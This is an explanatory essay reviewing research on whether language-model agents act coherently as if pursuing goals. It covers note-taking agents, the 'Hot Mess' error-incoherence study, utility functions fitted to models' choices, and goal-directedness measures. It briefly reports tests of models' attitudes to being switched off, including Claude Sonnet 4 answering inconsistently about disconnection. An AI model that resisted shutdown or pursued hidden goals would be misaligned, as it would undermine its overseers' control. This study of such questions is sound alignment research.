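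Even this severe shortage did not lead models to take useful notes on their own. The prompt described the note-taking tool, but GPT-5.5 wrote no notes on a test set of 337 questions. Another large model, GLM-5.3, produced no valid notes in 12,000 attempts, and only about 6% of the small model's attempts contained valid ones. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already shows, and the small model rarely wrote valid notes. Zhang and colleagues therefore collected about 6,000 runs by GLM-5.3, most of them successful, and had GLM-5.3 insert notes into them afterwards. They trained the small model to imitate these runs, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded valid notes as well as correct answers.

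After training, the agent answered 67.8% of test questions correctly, up from 36.9%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning without the example notes reached 57.5%, so about two thirds of the improvement did not depend on the notes. Some of that two thirds may have come from better searching.

These results are good evidence that training can improve what an agent keeps, but weak evidence that it makes the agent's main aim steadier, because the software restores the question word for word at every reset, however poor the agent's notes are. Training may have made the agent's intermediate aims more persistent, since the agent chooses its own next steps and records them in notes that it keeps between windows. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish this from better record-keeping. A more direct test would be to replace the question at a reset and leave the old notes in place. If the agent kept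 looking for the old answer, that would suggest it takes its aim from its notes rather than from the question.

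## Model size, thinking budgets and consistency

If limited capacity makes agents coherent, then adding capacity should make them less coherent. A language model with more parameters has more storage and does more computation per word, and a model that writes out longer reasoning before it answers has more time to deliberate. Other things equal, both should be less coherent than a small model that answers immediately. Two groups of experiments on consistency bear on this prediction. One tests whether a model fails in the same way each time it attempts a task, and the other tests whether its choices fit a single ranking of outcomes.

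In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents behave less as if they had a single goal, which he called the hot mess theory. His evidence was a small survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The survey measured people's impressions, and the instructions for ranking coherence mixed several senses of the word, from having one fixed utility function to not undermining oneself.

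### Variance in wrong answers

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for the same pattern in the errors of language models. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average result lies from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around their own average:

error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance.

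Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a coding agent tries to fix the same bug ten times, and four of its fixes pass a certain test. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the average error is 0.6. The average result is 0.4, which is 0.6 short of the target of 1, so the squared bias is 0.36. The other 0.24 is variance, and the error-incoherence is 0.24/0.6, or 40%. An agent that failed all ten times would score 0%, and one that passed nine times would score 90%. On a single pass/fail test the score always equals the pass rate, so the better agent counts as more incoherent. This need not happen over several tests, since an agent that always passes nine tests and always fails the tenth scores 0%.

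*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by the LessWrong user RobertM, objects that this measure is far from what people normally mean by incoherence. A model that hardly ever fails would score close to 100% on incoherence if its few failures had nothing in common. One of the researchers replied that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name for what they had studied. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure groups failures with different causes and remedies.

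### Long reasoning and larger budgets

The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's attitude to things like being switched off. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. In every setting, errors were more incoherent on tasks that took more reasoning or actions. When the researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, it switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt.

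Hard questions take longer, so difficulty might explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were much more incoherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long argument can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can, whichever model writes it, in which case the result would reflect the questions more than the models.

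Users of reasoning models can set a budget for how much the model may think. A larger budget made answers more accurate, and it made errors slightly less incoherent in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This is compatible with the previous finding, just as an extra hour in an exam may help every student even though the students who spend longest on a question are often lost.

The thinking budget is a better test of whether limits produce coherence than the length of an attempt, because the researchers set the budget, whereas length depends partly on how well the attempt is going. Larger budgets made errors slightly more consistent, the opposite of the prediction. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget gives a model more chances to correct itself. As a rough check, they counted how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" while reasoning, which can be a sign of backtracking. They found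 no clear relation between this count and error-incoherence on the science questions. On the general knowledge questions, errors were more incoherent where the models wrote "Wait" more often.

Combining several attempts had a much clearer effect. When the researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If squared bias were 0.36 and variance 0.24, averaging four answers would cut variance to 0.06 and error-incoherence from 40% to 14%. An agent acting in the world can seldom average its attempts, because it cannot undo the first before making the second.

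### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the study's largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On the easiest questions, their errors were also less incoherent. On the hardest, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy.

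As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell more slowly on the hardest questions. For example, if a larger model reduced squared bias from 0.5 to 0.25 and variance from 0.3 to 0.2, the share of its error that comes from variance would rise from 38% to 44%.

RobertM points out that error-incoherence fell as Gemma 3 models got larger in four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions, and reads most of the results as showing that larger models are equally or more coherent. In the discussion of *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers disputes that count but accepts that the relation to model size is complex, and calls only the relation to task length extremely robust. Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent in their revised summary. That seems right,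 and an inconsistent relationship gives little support to the prediction or to the hot mess theory.

Their last experiment comes closest to varying size alone. They trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a four-dimensional function by moving downhill in steps. Every network learned from the same 20,000 recorded runs, then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so their errors were more incoherent.

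Here the smaller networks did make more consistent errors, as the prediction requires, but partly because they stalled. After a certain number of steps they could no longer follow the path, and their results varied less once they stopped making progress. This resembles the robot waiter that always brings coffee because it can't hear the orders. As RobertM argues, these networks lacked the ability to reach the target, and nothing suggests that they were pursuing a different one.

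### Utility functions fitted to choices

The second group of experiments concerns preferences, where no answer is wrong. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then looked for a utility function that fitted the choices, allowing for some randomness. In their model each outcome *x* has a utility drawn from a bell curve with mean *μ<sub>x</sub>* and variance *σ<sub>x</sub>*<sup>2</sup>, so the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

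Φ((*μ<sub>x</sub>* − *μ<sub>y</sub>*) / √(*σ<sub>x</sub>*<sup>2</sup> + *σ<sub>y</sub>*<sup>2</sup>)),

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 1, for example, the model should choose the first 76% of the time.

This is a substantive test of consistency because the outcomes are states of the world rather than the model's own actions, and a thousand fitted numbers have to account for nearly 125,000 possible comparisons. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest language models produced cycles in less than 1%. In more capable models, fitted utilities also predicted new choices more accurately, and the value placed on a gamble was closer to the average value of its prizes, the value required by the expected utility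 axioms.

Mazeika and colleagues also found some evidence of an internal goal. Probes could read an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, more accurately in larger models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But the researchers did not test whether changing only the represented utility would change the model's choice.

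Newer models give similar results when the method is the same. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven recent models in four subject areas and predicted 94.4% of new choices on average.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) also reports that offering models outcomes they preferred as a reward for doing a task better had no reliable effect. A preference ranking that fits a model's answers may therefore have little influence on how hard the model works.

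Wang and colleagues made choices more consequential by requiring 20 models to carry out whichever task they chose. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions to answer (correlation −0.67). Some weaker models mostly picked whichever option came first or second, which creates cycles. Without the models with a strong bias of this kind, the correlation was −0.60. For choices between professional tasks it was only −0.25 and not significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include all the models, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the reason.

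Models tended to choose the shorter of two tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. A tendency to save output because of limited capacity does not explain this preference, since it was weaker for creative tasks of the same length, and the difference between tedious and creative tasks was greater in more capable models.

### Tests of whether the preferences hold

Averaging over both orders of the options hides some instability, because a model that always picks the option labelled A then looks indifferent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options. For some models, changing the framing of the scenario shifted the share of long-term choices by more than 20 percentage points. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) also found large inconsistencies,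 which depended on the form of the question and the model. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength varies, and that this variation affects choices only when two options are nearly equal.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) uses a stricter test. They took 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a seven-rung ladder. For example, if a statement described a village gaining clean water, a higher rung might describe a safer supply. Each model compared every rung with 30 other statements. A model that prefers the original to some other statement should also prefer the improved version, so the rate at which it chooses the rung over the other statements should never fall as the rungs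 go up. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that passed.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions, so consistency did not rise steadily with size. Reasoning made five of the six models more consistent and helped the smallest one most. This agrees with the finding on thinking budgets and again goes against the prediction.

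However, a model also passes the test if its choice never changes, for example because it rejects all seven rungs. Claude Opus 4.6's choices changed little from rung to rung. GPT-5.4 showed a clear upward trend in 66% of comparisons with reasoning, down from 77% without it. Some of the apparent gain from reasoning may therefore come from choices that change less between rungs rather than from better-ordered ones.

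The results also varied by subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of comparisons about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. A general shortage of capacity would not obviously affect one subject so much more than another.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) suggests how extra thinking could produce consistency. Models valued gambles closer to their average payoff when they could reason step by step, or when they saw the options together. Both conditions make it easier to calculate expected values. A model that applies the same calculation everywhere will make stable choices even if it has no settled attitude to risk. In some scenarios, adding an instruction to maximise a particular quantity caused most of the instability.

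### Why the two findings are compatible

Fitted utilities become more accurate as models improve, while errors on the hardest questions may become more incoherent. These results concern different properties, because the share of error that comes from variance does not by itself show whether an agent has a goal. An archer whose arrows scatter evenly around the bullseye is clearly aiming at a target, though all of the error is variance, while an archer whose arrows all hit the same tree may only have a bent sight.

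The test conditions also differ. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to answer a question about the state of the world with a single letter, while Hägele and colleagues studied long attempts at tasks with right answers. A model could rank all 500 outcomes without a cycle and still fail a difficult repair in a different way each time. Neither measure covers persistence, since a model that answers separate questions consistently may still drift from an assigned goal during a long job.

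### Size and skill

Most of these comparisons do not isolate capacity. Mazeika and colleagues use a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as a proxy for scale, and Wang and colleagues use an index of ability. Their results relate consistency to skill, which depends on training data and methods as well as the number of parameters. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities predicted 93.6% of new choices by a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters and 93.4% of those by DeepSeek-V3.2, which is far larger.

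Developers also often train small models to imitate large ones, which is called distillation. A small model may then inherit consistency that it would not have developed on its own, and Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation might even increase consistency. A larger model also does not necessarily have spare storage. If it has ten times the parameters of another model but trains on ten times as much text, it is just as short of room to memorise that text.

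A cleaner experiment would train models of several sizes on the same data, as Hägele and colleagues did with their downhill walkers, and compare their consistency both after equal training and at equal skill. If small models were more consistent only after equal training, that might be because they had learned less. If they were also more consistent at equal skill, that would be much stronger evidence that capacity affects consistency.

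### A direct measure of goal-directedness

Such an experiment would need a measure that separates aims from errors. One candidate is maximum entropy goal-directedness, which MacDermott and colleagues applied to the mouse and its cheese, but skill affects this measure too, since random mistakes lower the score even if the aim is the same. A mouse that finds the cheese 60% of the time scores 0.02, one that finds it 90% of the time scores 0.37, and one that always finds it scores the maximum of 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour depends on the cheese just as reliably.

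MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. They calculated one score with the world's actual reward as the target, and a second with whichever utility function over squares best predicted the agent's moves. Both scores fell towards zero when they made the agent act at random more often. When they enlarged the goal region from one square to four, the first score fell because it became easier to succeed by accident. The second stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves well.

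Comparing the two scores could help distinguish the ways a small agent fails. An agent that errs at random would score low on both, while one that reliably pursues the wrong square would score low for the actual reward and high for the best-fitting utility function. But an agent that always gets stuck in the same corner could also have a high second score, as if it wanted to be there. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on the situations in which one observes the agent, and that a spurious goal may predict behaviour well until those situations change. Moving the walls would help distinguish an agent that seeks the corner from one that cannot get out of it.

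The choice of target matters even more for a language model, because almost any fixed way of writing looks fully goal-directed towards the text it produces. The target therefore has to be something the text affects, such as whether a program passes its tests. To compute the measure, researchers must also run alternative policies in the same environment, and the calculation may become intractable in large environments.
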